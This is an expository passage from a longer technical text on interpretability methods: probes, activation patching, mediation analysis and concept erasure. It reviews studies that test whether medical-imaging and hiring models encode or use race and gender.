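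Dialect is perhaps the hardest case, because changing it means rewriting every sentence. Tonneau and colleagues had a native speaker check their translations into African American Vernacular English, but the translated requests still differed from the originals in reading level. One of their models, OLMo 2, never identified these writers as Black when asked, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other two models' advice. OLMo 2 might have been responding to an estimate of race that didn't appear in its answers, or only to the grammar, and no change to the input could show which.

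## Reading a factor from the model's activations

Someone with access to OLMo 2's activations could look directly for an estimate of the writer's race, usually by training a probe on the activations.

### How to train and score a probe

The analyst runs the model on inputs with known labels, such as résumés with racially coded names, and records the activations at one layer. The model's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe for two groups multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability:

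$$P(\text{group B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)}}$$

Here **h** is the list of activations, **w** is the probe's list of weights and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts **w** and *b* to make the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. Because **w** has one number for each activation, it is also a direction, though it may differ from the direction between the two groups' averages.

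Accuracy is the share of inputs that the probe classifies correctly. Many studies instead report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe assigns a higher probability to a random member of the group than to a random nonmember. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

The probe has to be scored on held-out data, meaning inputs not used to train it. A layer can have thousands of activations, and when there are more activations than examples, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels, even random ones. Its accuracy on the training examples is therefore almost worthless as evidence.

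Held-out data may not be enough if the same words appear in both sets. A probe could learn a list of names and their usual races, then recognize the same names in new résumés. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, describes a check that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, called a control task. The analyst gives each distinct word a random label and trains a second probe to predict these labels, which it can only do by memorizing them. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

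$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

If a probe can learn random labels for first names as well as it learns race, its success may reflect its capacity to memorize. Learning the random labels is called a control task, and a probe's selectivity is how much more accurate it is on the real task than on the control. Linear probes tend to have high selectivity and more complex ones low selectivity. Control tasks work best for properties of single words, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to design one for a whole sentence. A résumé that suggests race through many small details would raise the same difficulty.

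### Equal scores, unequal effects

In the toy screener, the score depends on *u* but not on *v*, although both units are 0 for group A and 1 for group B. A probe on either unit with a weight of 10 and a constant of −5 gives group B applicants a 99.3% probability of being in group B, and group A applicants 0.7%. Both probes classify every applicant correctly, including new ones. Both do no better than chance on new applicants with random labels, so their selectivity is equally high.

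A control task can show whether a probe succeeds by using information in the activations or by memorizing the labels, but it can't show whether the rest of the network uses that information.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with a small network built to add three whole numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, using three hidden units.

| Hidden unit | What it computes | Value for the input (1, 2, 3) | Weight in the output |
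|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | *x* + *y* | 3 | 0 |
| *h*₂ | *x* + *y* + *z* | 6 | 1 |
| *h*₃ | *z* | 3 | 0 |

The network's output depends only on *h*₂, which adds all three numbers at once. But an analyst might suspect that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third, as a person might. Probes for *x* + *y* in *h*₁ and for *z* in *h*₃ would be perfectly accurate, which would seem to support this. The analyst could test the idea by replacing the value of *h*₁ with its value for the input (4, 5, 6), which is 9. A network that worked in two steps would now output 9 + 3 = 12, but this one still outputs 6.

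The same gap appeared in a real network. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge how the meanings of two sentences are related. This partly requires working out how the sentences' object phrases are related. Probes could predict that relation from nearly every location the researchers examined, and correcting for selectivity didn't change this result. But when the researchers swapped activations between inputs, only a few locations affected the answer in the way the relation should.

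Networks often encode information that doesn't help with their task. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on examples that all had the same value of some property, so the property couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the models' activations. Differences between inputs tend to leave traces in later layers unless training pushes the network to discard them.

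### Race in medical images

The best-studied case of models encoding a forbidden factor comes from medical imaging. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, a task radiologists generally believe to be impossible. The AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. The researchers tested whether other differences between patients could explain the result, but a model given age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Some information about race survived even when they shrank the X-rays to 4 by 4 pixels.

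The researchers concluded that a network's ability to predict race from medical images creates an enormous risk for every use of AI in medical imaging. But a network trained to predict race shows only that the images contain that information. The researchers also froze networks trained to detect disease and trained a new final layer on each to predict race, which amounts to a probe. The new layers could also predict race, even where race and disease were poorly correlated.

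Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) repeated this test to compare networks in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. Each row of the table describes a network whose activations they probed for race, using the same collection of chest X-rays.

| Network | AUROC, White | AUROC, Asian | AUROC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
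| Trained to detect disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The probe identified race as well from the activations of a network that had never processed a medical image as from those of the disease detectors. Its success therefore can't show that the disease detectors had learned to recognize race, let alone that they used it in a diagnosis. Glocker and colleagues also examined the main patterns of variation in a disease detector's activations and found no obvious grouping by race, though some statistical tests suggested an association between race and the model's outputs. They reported no strong evidence that the models used race, and warned that their methods could miss a weak effect.

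Kim, Kim and colleagues measured the difference between encoding and use more directly in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (June 2026). They used 230,697 chest X-rays to probe six models for 24 patient characteristics. For each characteristic, they subtracted the part of the activations that a linear formula could predict from that characteristic. For a characteristic with two values, this roughly means removing the difference between the two groups' averages. They then trained a new classifier to detect findings such as pneumonia from what was left, and measured how much worse it did.

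| Characteristic | AUROC of the probe | Loss of diagnostic AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Removing the characteristic that was easiest to read made almost no difference, while removing heart failure, which was harder to read, made the most difference. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a 2025 study, reported that one chest X-ray model encoded demographic information beyond the level of human radiologists. Kim and colleagues found that removing race from what appears to be the same model, CheXzero, reduced its performance by only 0.0013.

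These losses are weaker evidence of non-use than they seem. They measure accuracy, and a factor can change a model's outputs without making them more accurate. Removing the group signal from the toy screener would change 30 decisions, and would improve the screener if the employer wants the most qualified applicants. The researchers also trained a new classifier after each removal, so the result describes what a classifier needs, not what the original one did. They call their measure associational and don't claim it establishes causal reliance.

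Unequal performance across racial groups doesn't establish that a model relied on race either. In the same study, the models' diagnostic AUROC differed by an average of 0.069 between the racial groups they performed best and worst on. Removing race from the six main models barely changed their gap, from 0.071 to 0.070. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to differences in how common the findings are in each group and how they appear on the X-ray. By contrast, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) found demographic information in disease models for X-rays, eye scans and skin images, and argues that this encoding leads to gaps in fairness. Probes can't easily resolve this disagreement, because a model might encode race and perform unequally for the same underlying reason.

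A race probe may also detect something other than race. *RadDiff* (2026) attributes most of the success in predicting race from medical images to non-biological confounders. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a 2022 study of heart ultrasound videos, suggests that its models predicted race through characteristics known to differ between racial groups. A race probe is named for the labels on its training examples, but it learns whatever best separates those examples.

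The same problem would affect a probe of OLMo 2. If an analyst trained it on requests in two dialects, it could distinguish them by grammar alone. It would be better to train the probe on requests that state the writer's race outright, then apply it to requests that differ only in dialect. If it still separated the writers, the model would probably have a representation of race that both explicit statements and dialect activate, but the analyst would still not know whether that representation affected the advice.

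### What a failed probe leaves open

A linear probe can miss information that a network uses, so a failed probe does not rule out that the network used the factor. Glocker and colleagues therefore go too far in treating a successful probe as a necessary condition for use.

Suppose a screener has two hidden units, *r* and *s*, that always match for applicants in group A and always differ for applicants in group B.

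| Group | *r* | *s* | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | half |
| A | 1 | 1 | half |
| B | 0 | 1 | half |
| B | 1 | 0 | half |

Each unit is 1 for half of each group, so neither alone can be used to tell the groups apart. A linear probe trained on both units gives every applicant a 50% probability of being in group B. But the next layer can compute the absolute difference between *r* and *s*, which is 0 for group A and 1 for group B, and deduct two points when the difference is 1.

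Similarly, in the X-ray study, after Kim and colleagues removed the linear signal, a more flexible classifier could still read race from the activations with an AUROC of 0.91, and sex with 0.97. The later layers of a network are flexible in the same way, so they might use information that a linear probe can't find.

A more powerful probe creates the opposite problem. Gichoya's team showed that a powerful enough classifier can work out race from the raw pixels, so a powerful probe's success on the activations may reflect its own computation. Belinkov reports that some researchers favor the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information is present, while others favor simple probes, because a complex one may find features that the network doesn't use.

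A probe can also fail because the analyst chose the wrong layer, had too few examples or trained it on the wrong population. A probe trained on names might miss an estimate of race that the model infers from colleges. As a precaution, the analyst can try the same procedure on a property that the model certainly uses, such as years of experience. If that fails too, the failure to find race is very weak evidence that the activations don't encode it.

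### Tools that describe activations

A probe can look only for a property that somebody has already named. Researchers have developed several tools that describe activations without a list of suspects:

- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks an activation pattern down into a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction, and a language model usually writes a short label for it based on the texts that activate it.
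- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "What does the model believe about this applicant?"
- A natural-language autoencoder produces a free-form description of an activation pattern, without needing a question.

In symbols, a sparse autoencoder approximates the activations as

$$\mathbf{h} \approx \mathbf{c} + f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots$$

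where **c** is a constant, each **d** is a feature's direction, each *f* is how strongly that feature is present, and nearly all the *f* values are zero for any one input.

Researchers turned to such dictionaries largely because single neurons seemed to respond to mixtures of unrelated concepts. If most neurons had one main job each, analysts could inspect them directly, without training a dictionary that may introduce errors. Changing one neuron would also be less likely to disturb unrelated concepts. But many neurons could still share the job of representing a concept such as race. Knowing each neuron's job also would not show which neurons matter to a decision, since in the toy screener *v* has exactly one job and no effect on the score.

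### Testing the tools on known causes

Do descriptions of activations help anyone work out why a model behaved as it did? The difficulty in testing this is that the true cause is usually unknown. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, got around it with a procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which finds causes by editing prompts and rerunning them:

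1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Another language model reads the answers and picks out unexpected behavior.
3. It tries about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, reruns the model after each one and records how often the behavior still occurs.
4. A judge, also a language model, scores how well these experiments support the proposed explanation.

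In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code because of the names of a function's two inputs, "max" and "min". The function call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", which doesn't change how the code works, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers.

The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would substantially change a particular behavior. They labeled a claim true if the edit had changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was 15 points or less. The labels come from the reruns, so they don't depend on anybody's explanation. The false claims were plausible, because the investigator had thought them worth testing. After filtering out vague, confounded and unrepeatable cases,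 they had 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 about a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

A third language model, the predictor, then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition, it received only the conversation and the proposed edit. In the other conditions, it could also use one of the three reading tools up to five times. The table shows the AUROC for the claims about Gemma-3-27B.

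| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's predictions, and two tools made Gemini's considerably worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, for a model that reasons before answering, and with more or fewer uses of each tool. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, without success.

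The predictors did use the tools, and this sometimes helped. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked for a small model to power a chatbot and recommended one that can't generate text. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from those that can't, so the predictor correctly lowered its estimate that the edit would matter.

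In another case, the autoencoder's descriptions misled the predictor. Gemma looked up a streamer called "xqc", whom the user never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting in the prompt, and changing that setting stopped the behavior. But the descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that the setting didn't matter.

The main problem was that the descriptions usually covered both the suspected cause and the behavior but left out the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly described the suspected cause as producing the behavior for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Looser hints of a connection appeared for 47% of true claims, but also for 30% of false ones. Adding these hints to the predictor's estimate based on the conversation improved its AUROC by just 0.001.

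For a hiring model, then, a description such as "the applicant is probably Black" is roughly as informative as a successful probe. The résumé may well suggest the applicant's race, so a model that understands the résumé could represent race whether or not race affects the decision. The same kinds of tools have done better in audits of models with planted behaviors, where a revealing concept often shows up even though nothing in the prompt suggests it.

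Some researchers defend the tools as a source of hypotheses for other methods to test. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behavior and asked for five guesses at the cause. For every behavior, the right cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The comparison didn't test scanning thousands of decisions for something nobody has thought to look for, and a tool might still be valuable for that.

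The researchers also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behavior. The trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the conversation. When two models were trained on the same data about one of them, that model predicted its own behavior no better than the other did, so its success gave no sign of special access to its own workings.

The study has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. It covers only causes that a clean edit to the prompt can reveal, and in such cases an analyst can simply run the edit, for about two dollars per investigation. Reading tools would be most useful where no clean edit exists, as with dialect, and they might perform differently there. The true claims also involve changes of at least 50 points, far larger than the racial gaps of a few points that input tests have found in hiring models. Tools that can't help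 with large effects seem unlikely to help with small ones, but the study didn't test this.

The researchers also gave the predictors read-only access, because letting them change activations would have come close to letting them run the experiment whose result they were supposed to predict. This leaves two explanations for the tools' failure. The causal connection may be present in the activations, where better tools could find it, or it may be visible only in the weights and the connections between units. In the toy screener, it is only in the weights. Since *u* and *v* have the same value for every applicant, no one could determine from the activations alone which of them lowers the score.

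## Changing the model's internals to test for use

An analyst who can't read the toy screener's weights can still find out whether *u* or *v* matters by changing one of them and running the rest of the network. Researchers run the same kind of test on language models, which have far too many weights to trace by hand. But they first have to find the right component, and changing it can easily disturb something else.

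### Patching, ablation and erasure

In activation patching, an analyst copies activations from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure, which for a hiring model would go as follows:

1. Run the model on a résumé with a White-coded name and save the activations.
2. Run it on the same résumé with a Black-coded name, but overwrite the activations of one component, such as a layer or a unit, with the saved ones.
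3. Compare the output with the outputs of the two ordinary runs.
4. Repeat for the other components.

The choice of inputs determines what the test can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The analyst can copy in activations from "The Louvre is in", which differs only in the landmark. If copying a component's activations moves the answer toward "Paris", that component carries information that depends on the landmark. A component that only registers that the sentence is in English has the same activations for both prompts, so copying them has no effect.

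Ablation needs no second input. The analyst replaces a component's activations with zeros (zero ablation) or with their average over many inputs (mean ablation). Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching because ablation removes all the information the component carried, relevant or not.

Concept erasure targets a direction instead of a component. If $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ is the direction scaled to a length of 1, the edited activations are

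$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{d}})\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}$$

The expression in brackets measures how far the activations extend along the direction. Subtracting the part of the activations along the direction leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged.

Even in the toy screener, the result depends on the replacement value. The table shows the scores of applicants with *q* = 7 when an analyst fixes *u* at the same value for everybody.

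| Value of *u* | Method | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Patch from group A, or zero ablation | 7, interview | 6.5, interview |
| 0.5 | Mean ablation | 6.25, interview | 5.75, no interview |
| 1 | Patch from group B | 5.5, no interview | 5, no interview |

All three edits shrink the gap in scores from 2 points to 0.5, which remains because that part of the gap bypasses *u*. The first edit makes the decisions equal by restoring group B's interviews, and the last does so by taking away group A's. Mean ablation, the second edit, changes no decisions. Zero is a good choice here only because it happens to be group A's value, and in a language model it usually has no such meaning.

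Erasing the group direction (1, 1) sets both *u* and *v* to 0, so it gives the same result as the first row. It would show that the screener uses something along that direction, but it would not rule out that *v* plays a part.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis gives these comparisons a standard form. For example, a drug may affect a disease directly but also cause headaches that patients treat with aspirin. If the aspirin also affects the disease, the drug has an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats the parts of a language model as mediators between its input and output.

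In the toy screener, let *Y*(*g*, *u*) be the score of a group B applicant with a given group signal and a given value of *u*. Both are 1 for this applicant and would be 0 in group A. The effects of changing the applicant's group are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total} &= Y(0,0) - Y(1,1)\\
\text{direct} &= Y(0,1) - Y(1,1)\\
\text{indirect} &= Y(1,0) - Y(1,1)
\end{aligned}$$

With *q* = 7, the total effect is 7 − 5 = 2 points. The direct effect is 5.5 − 5 = 0.5, and the indirect effect through the unit *u* is 6.5 − 5 = 1.5, so *u* carries 75% of the effect on the score. But holding *u* at 0 restores all 30 interviews that group B lost, and removing the direct path restores none, so *u* accounts for 100% of the changed decisions.

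The second percentage depends on the cutoff. If the employer had set the cutoff at 5.2 or 6.8 instead of 6, the same 110 applicants would get interviews, and *u* would still carry 75% of the effect on scores. The table shows how many decisions change if the analyst removes one path's deduction from group B, or imposes it on group A.

| Cutoff | Remove *u*'s deduction from B | Remove direct deduction from B | Impose *u*'s deduction on A | Impose direct deduction on A |
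|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 30 gained | 30 gained | 0 lost | 0 lost |
| 6 | 30 gained | 0 gained | 30 lost | 0 lost |
| 6.8 | 0 gained | 0 gained | 30 lost | 30 lost |

At 6.8, either deduction alone is enough to deny an applicant the interview, so an analyst who only removed deductions one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither path mattered. At 5.2, it takes both deductions, so an analyst who only added them one at a time would make the same mistake. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that one kind of patch tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behavior, while the other tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. An expert who tells a court that a component carried "three quarters of the effect" should therefore say which outcome they measured and which kind of patch they used.

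Vig and colleagues studied gender stereotypes in GPT-2, a family of OpenAI models from 2019. They divided the probability of the pronoun that goes against a stereotype by the probability of the one that fits it. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The total effect was the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

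That number measures more than bias. A model with no stereotype about nurses would start with a ratio of 1 and still have a total effect of about 12, because "man" is a gendered word. The analysis is better evidence of where information about gender passes through the model than of bias. Across 2,873 sentences, the average total effect was 112 in the small version of GPT-2 but only 0.12 in the same network with random weights, so the effect comes from training.

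A few components produced most of the effect. In a test about which person a pronoun refers to, changing 10 of the small model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words, had as much effect as changing all of them. In the nurse test, changing about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of changing them all. But testing single neurons would have missed nearly the whole effect. The indirect effects of changing neurons one at a time added up to 4, whereas changing them all at once gave 112.

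In the toy screener, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total because the score is a simple sum. They may not add up this way in a network with more complicated steps, and redundant units can each have an indirect effect of zero. In some models, when researchers disable certain attention heads, others that are normally inactive take over the task. In one study these made up for about 70% of the loss, so a test that disabled the main component would measure only the remaining 30%.

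### Removing race and gender from hiring models

Karvonen and Marks ran the best-known test of this kind on hiring decisions. They told a model to act as a candidate screening agent, gave it a real résumé from an IT worker, and asked whether to interview the candidate. In some prompts they asked for only a yes or no, and in others for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer. Each prompt also included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a brief legal reminder to several paragraphs on fair hiring.

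With simple prompts, these instructions seemed to work, and the four open models tested had racial gaps of about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered yes or no. Asking for reasoning removed those gaps, but they returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

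Whenever a gap appeared, it favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Meta's text praises diversity, which could have explained the gaps, but they remained about as large after the researchers deleted those passages. A description of Palantir, a data analysis company, also produced the same pattern.

For the internal test, they used the four open models, whose activations anyone can change. They found the race and gender directions from differences in average activations, adjusted for how much each activation normally varies. Then they moved every activation pattern to the midpoint between the two groups:

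$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \sum_{\text{race, gender}} (\mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{d}} - b)\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}$$

Here *b* is halfway between the two groups' average positions along the direction. Setting *b* = 0 would give ordinary erasure. The edit was applied to every token in every layer. It reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in all the realistic settings tested, and usually to less than 1.

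In the college test, the models favored candidates affiliated with Howard or Morehouse, and the edit greatly reduced that preference too. The edit used directions found in a separate set of invented scenarios, such as credit decisions, in which names signaled race. If the models had been responding only to the colleges' prestige or location, an edit built from names would probably not have reduced the preference so much. Karvonen and Marks call this their strongest evidence that the models inferred race.

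Removing the similar traces that names and colleges leave in the activations eliminated most of the difference in decisions, which is good evidence of reliance. We would expect this result if the models estimate something like race from either clue and use the estimate. A probe could have shown only that the traces were similar.

But "something like race" could include associations with race as well as race itself. Black-coded names and historically Black colleges might both suggest a candidate who has overcome disadvantage or would make a workforce more diverse. A direction built from the difference between two groups of names would include any such association. A court might still find that a preference based on an assumption about Black candidates is disparate treatment, but it would be too simple to say that the model has "a race direction".

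Besides closing the gaps, the edit raised the share of candidates that Gemma-3 12B accepted in the realistic setting from 53.5% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. But moving both groups to a midpoint should bring them closer together without changing the average much, so the 13.5-point rise suggests that the edit made this model more lenient toward everyone. In simple settings, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. Gemma-3 12B also lost 3.7 points on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, while the other three models lost between 0.1 and 1.1.

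The main results don't include a comparison with equally large edits along unrelated directions, which would help separate the effect of removing race from the effect of disturbing the model. They also concern average gaps, so they don't show whether each candidate gets the same decision under both names after the edit. In the toy screener, mean ablation would leave all 30 contested decisions different under the two names.

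The researchers edited only the open models, so this internal evidence doesn't cover the 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision. In one case, the model accepted Tamika Williams, saying her military technology experience was transferable, then rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly on the grounds that he lacked experience at modern technology companies. Neither explanation mentioned race or gender. The study therefore contains no decision for which the researchers showed both that the explanation omitted the factor and that the factor was the internal cause.

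### A race representation that didn't carry over

In earlier work, edits to a model's internals transferred less well from one prompt to another. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, gave two small models short profiles of college and job applicants, whose names signaled whether they were White, Black, Asian or Latino. Gemma 2B admitted 62% of applicants with White names and 50% of those with Black names. When it was told not to discriminate, its bias in hiring more than doubled.

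Instead of comparing averages, they used a method called distributed alignment search, which looks for a subspace, or set of directions, that has the right effect on decisions:

1. Take two applicants with different names and qualifications.
2. Replace the part of the first applicant's activations that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part from the second.
3. Compare the model's decision with the one it makes when the second applicant's name replaces the first's in the text.
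4. Adjust the subspace until the two decisions agree as often as possible.

This compares the internal edit with a counterfactual input test. The difference in qualifications matters because a subspace that carried only the second applicant's overall verdict would often give the wrong answer. On new profiles, Gemma's decisions after the edit agreed with the input test in up to 85% of admissions cases and 84% of hiring cases. The researchers balanced the cases so that changing the name changed the decision about half the time, so an edit that did nothing should score around 50%.

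They then tried to remove the bias, either by replacing each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races or by deleting the subspace. Their bias score is 0 if applicants with the same qualifications always get the same decision, and 50 if the model always accepts two races and rejects the other two. The percentages in the table are the lowest and highest acceptance rates among the groups.

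| Edit to Gemma | Admissions | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 (50–62%) | 8.6 (62–70%) |
| Average over races | 5.8 (58–63%) | 5.3 (66–68%) |
| Delete race subspace | 2.6 (61–65%) | 0 (0%) |
| Delete random subspace | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |

The perfect bias scores come from a model that rejects everybody. Each subspace has 500 dimensions, about a quarter of the 2,048 in Gemma's activations, so deleting one can easily break the model. A random edit would look like the best way to remove racial bias if an analyst reported only the bias score.

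When the researchers used the subspace from admissions on hiring decisions, averaging reduced the bias from 7.3 to 2.7, but deleting a random subspace also reduced it, to 4.0. When they turned the admissions profile into a bulleted list, averaging cut acceptance rates from around 40% to between 1% and 5%. When the profile stated the applicant's race, averaging worked no better than replacing all of the layer's activations with their average.

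Stating race also reversed Gemma's bias. It had favored applicants with White names, but it admitted 19% of applicants described as White and 57% of those described as Black. A model that treats names and labels this differently may not have a single internal estimate of an applicant's race.

Karvonen and Marks's edit may have carried over so much better because their models were five to ten times larger, or because they moved activations along single directions throughout the network, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited a large subspace at one point. No experiment has separated these explanations. Karvonen and Marks also used an easier test. As Nguyen and Tan point out, reducing bias only requires disturbing part of a race representation, while a successful swap has to produce the decision the model would make for a particular other race. A successful swap is therefore stronger evidence that the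 analyst has found what the model uses.

### Other attempts to trace race and gender

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, asked whether a model could lose a stereotype and still recognize demographic groups. They had Gemma-2-9B assign a race or gender to names, where there is a right answer, and to professions, where any pattern is a stereotype. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that most influenced the name task, then set them to zero.

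For race, this brought the model's answers about professions 34% closer to an even split but lowered its accuracy on names by 2%. For gender, the stereotype measure fell by 6% and accuracy rose slightly. The model could still tell which names were Black while relying less on race in its answers about jobs, so detecting a factor and using it are at least partly separate in this model.

Small changes in method led to very different results. When Shan and Mueller removed only the features that two selection methods agreed on, racial stereotyping could increase by more than 95%. A similar edit aimed at assumptions about education made them 75.5% worse, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's degree" for almost every job. Even the successful race edit weakened stereotypes about engineers but strengthened those about janitors. Many of the influential features responded to formal or technical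 language rather than to race, so an analyst looking for features with racial labels might have missed them.

*Fairness Pruning* (2026) reports a similar problem with neurons. Setting more bias-related neurons to zero didn't steadily reduce the bias, and could reverse its direction. The method chose neurons by how strongly they responded to a demographic change, regardless of whether they pushed the answer up or down. Two analysts who each tried only one size of edit could therefore report opposite effects.

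In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) looked for neurons connected with race in three open models. They gave the models sentences from clinical notes that mentioned a patient's language or country and asked for the patient's race. Llama-3.1-8B labeled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. The researchers then reversed and amplified the activations of neurons associated with the wrong answer. For the most common kind of error, this corrected about 80% of Llama's answers, 75% of Mistral-7B's and all of Qwen2.5-7B's.

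These corrections are less impressive than they look, because the prompt offered only three answers and the most effective neurons were those tied to explicit racial labels. Suppressing the neurons that promote the word "Asian" makes that answer less likely and leaves only two others. The task also asked for race directly, so it can't show that the models would use race in a decision where it was irrelevant. A more useful finding is that strong activation was a poor guide to influence. In Llama, one group of neurons associated with Asian languages and countries was consistently active, while the neurons for explicit labels had negative average activations. Changing the first group still had less effect than changing the second.

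Wang and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, the stage that had increased the effect of demographics on hiring choices. In Olmo-3-32B, post-training barely changed how a candidate's demographics contributed to the decision in the early layers. By the final layer, it had shifted the contributions of being female and being Black toward hiring, and the contribution of being disabled slightly against it. The model's safety training examples contained less material advocating equality for disabled people than for women or racial minorities. This imbalance is a plausible cause of the different shifts, but establishing that would require retraining the model on different examples.

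### Incomplete edits and collateral damage

An edit meant to remove a concept may leave some of it in place, in which case the output may not change even though the model uses the concept. The edit may also remove other things, which can change the output even if the model doesn't use the concept.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both problems. They trained separate "validation" probes, which played no part in designing the edits, and applied them to the activations before and after each edit. Completeness is how closely the probe's answer about the target property matches the intended one. If the edit is supposed to turn a singular noun into a plural one, completeness is the probability that the probe gives to "plural". Selectivity is how little the probes' answers about other properties change, which is a different meaning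 from the selectivity of a probe. Reliability combines the two:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{2 \times \text{completeness} \times \text{selectivity}}{\text{completeness} + \text{selectivity}}$$

This kind of average is low if either part is low. An edit that does nothing therefore scores low, because its reliability is close to zero even though it is perfectly selective.

They tested six methods on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb has to agree with "boy", not "keys". The target property was the subject's grammatical number (singular or plural), and the other property was the number of the noun nearer the verb. These are the scores in the final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

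| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear swap to the other value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear swap | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Nonlinear swap | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear swap | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

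The removal methods disturbed the other noun least but left most of the target in place. After an INLP edit, the probe still gave one of the two answers an average probability of about 83%, compared with the 50% expected from complete removal. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes activations to the other value instead of deleting the property, and it was nearly twice as reliable. No method was reliable in every layer. The nonlinear swaps did better than AlterRep in the first nine layers but worse in the last three.

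Canby and colleagues suggest that removal does badly because no real input corresponds to its result. An analyst can replace "boy" with "boys", but no English noun is neither singular nor plural, so BERT has never processed a word that would produce the edited activations. The validation probes have never processed such activations either, so some of the low completeness may be probe error. The comparison also covers only one older model and two grammatical properties.

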